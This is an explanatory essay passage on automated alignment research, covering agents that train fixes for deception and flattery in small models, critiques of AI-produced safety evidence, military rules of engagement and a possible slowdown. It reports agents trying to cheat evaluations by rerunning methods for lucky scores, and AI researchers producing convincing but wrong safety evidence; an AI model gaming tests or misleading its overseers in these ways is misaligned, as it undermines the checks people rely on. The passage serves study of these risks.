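Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten failures to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. These methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

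Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and each researcher was paid $150 an hour. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good, luck alone would put the top score about 2.6 standard errors above its true value.

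In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the early version's score on the same kind of audit that produced those figures.

The study is weaker evidence about value learning than its results might suggest. Most of the ten failures violate standards that people have already put into words, and researchers already had tests for them, whereas inferring a wish that nobody stated is harder to score. Another version of the report has the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

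Value learning over long runs may also be much slower to study. Each method in the main experiment took about 30 minutes to train. If researchers had to watch a four-day run to see whether a method worked, five agents would need 120 days to try 150 methods. At the faster rate, task horizons would double in that time. More agents could run more tests at once, but Chen and colleagues also worry that slow testing may cause alignment to improve more slowly than capability.

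*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) raises the deeper objection that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a new model is safe, even if they are not trying to sabotage the work. Much alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly, such as how far a result on a weak model applies to a strong one. Training these systems to win human approval would leave mainly the mistakes that people are least likely to catch.

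Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all fail, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 percent, a thousand times higher. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share flaws. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here people could discover the mistake by releasing the dangerous model.

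Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using tests rather than human opinion to decide which methods work. Their agents tried to cheat in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by rerunning a method and hoping for a lucky score, but none of the reported results came from these attempts. Research by AI agents therefore looks promising for fixing known failures that have good tests, but it is unproven for deciding whether an agent can safely run without checks.

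### Military agents

Armed forces need a separate estimate, because jamming can make a check impossible however much they spend. For a drone that loses contact 36 seconds before impact, commanders have to settle nearly everything before launch. They may get more from exact rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against what a force may use its weapons, than from learned values. A weapon limited to a fixed list of permitted areas, targets and times is easier to test than one that makes exceptions based on what its commander probably wants.

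Exact rules work well when an agent has a safe response to any situation the rules do not cover. A drone can disarm itself when a tank formation scatters, but a supply boat cannot safely return to port if the port is under attack. Agents on longer missions and agents that prepare options for commanders therefore need narrow value learning, much as commercial agents do.

### What an extra year or two would buy

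Amodei hopes that slowing frontier AI development could gain an "extra year or two". If agents' task horizons double every four months, a one-year delay would leave them at 12.5 percent of what they would otherwise have been, and a two-year delay at about 1.6 percent. If they double every seven months, the figures are about 30 and 9 percent. Customers could offset part of the delay by giving existing agents more freedom. Letting agents run unattended for twice as long would offset about one doubling of capability.

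For someone who thinks the world needs ambitious value learning, two years is probably too short to solve the problem, but it would postpone irreversible decisions. Those who rely on narrow learning and human checks would gain more, because developers could use the time to fix impossible training tasks, improve monitoring and learn from the mistakes of agents already in use.

A slowdown would give MONA's supporters time to find out whether it works on large models and long tasks. If the slowdown bound every developer, MONA's lower performance would also be easier to accept, since no rival could exploit it. The extra time might determine whether LawZero can show a working Scientist AI before other designs get too far ahead. Bengio says the work would not take a decade, but most of it remains to be done.

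A slowdown would give automated alignment research more time for slow experiments, enough for about three of the 120-day searches in each extra year, but it would also delay more capable AI researchers. Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's co-authors, expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026. If Irving is right, methods that pass every test during the extra years could still fail on later models.
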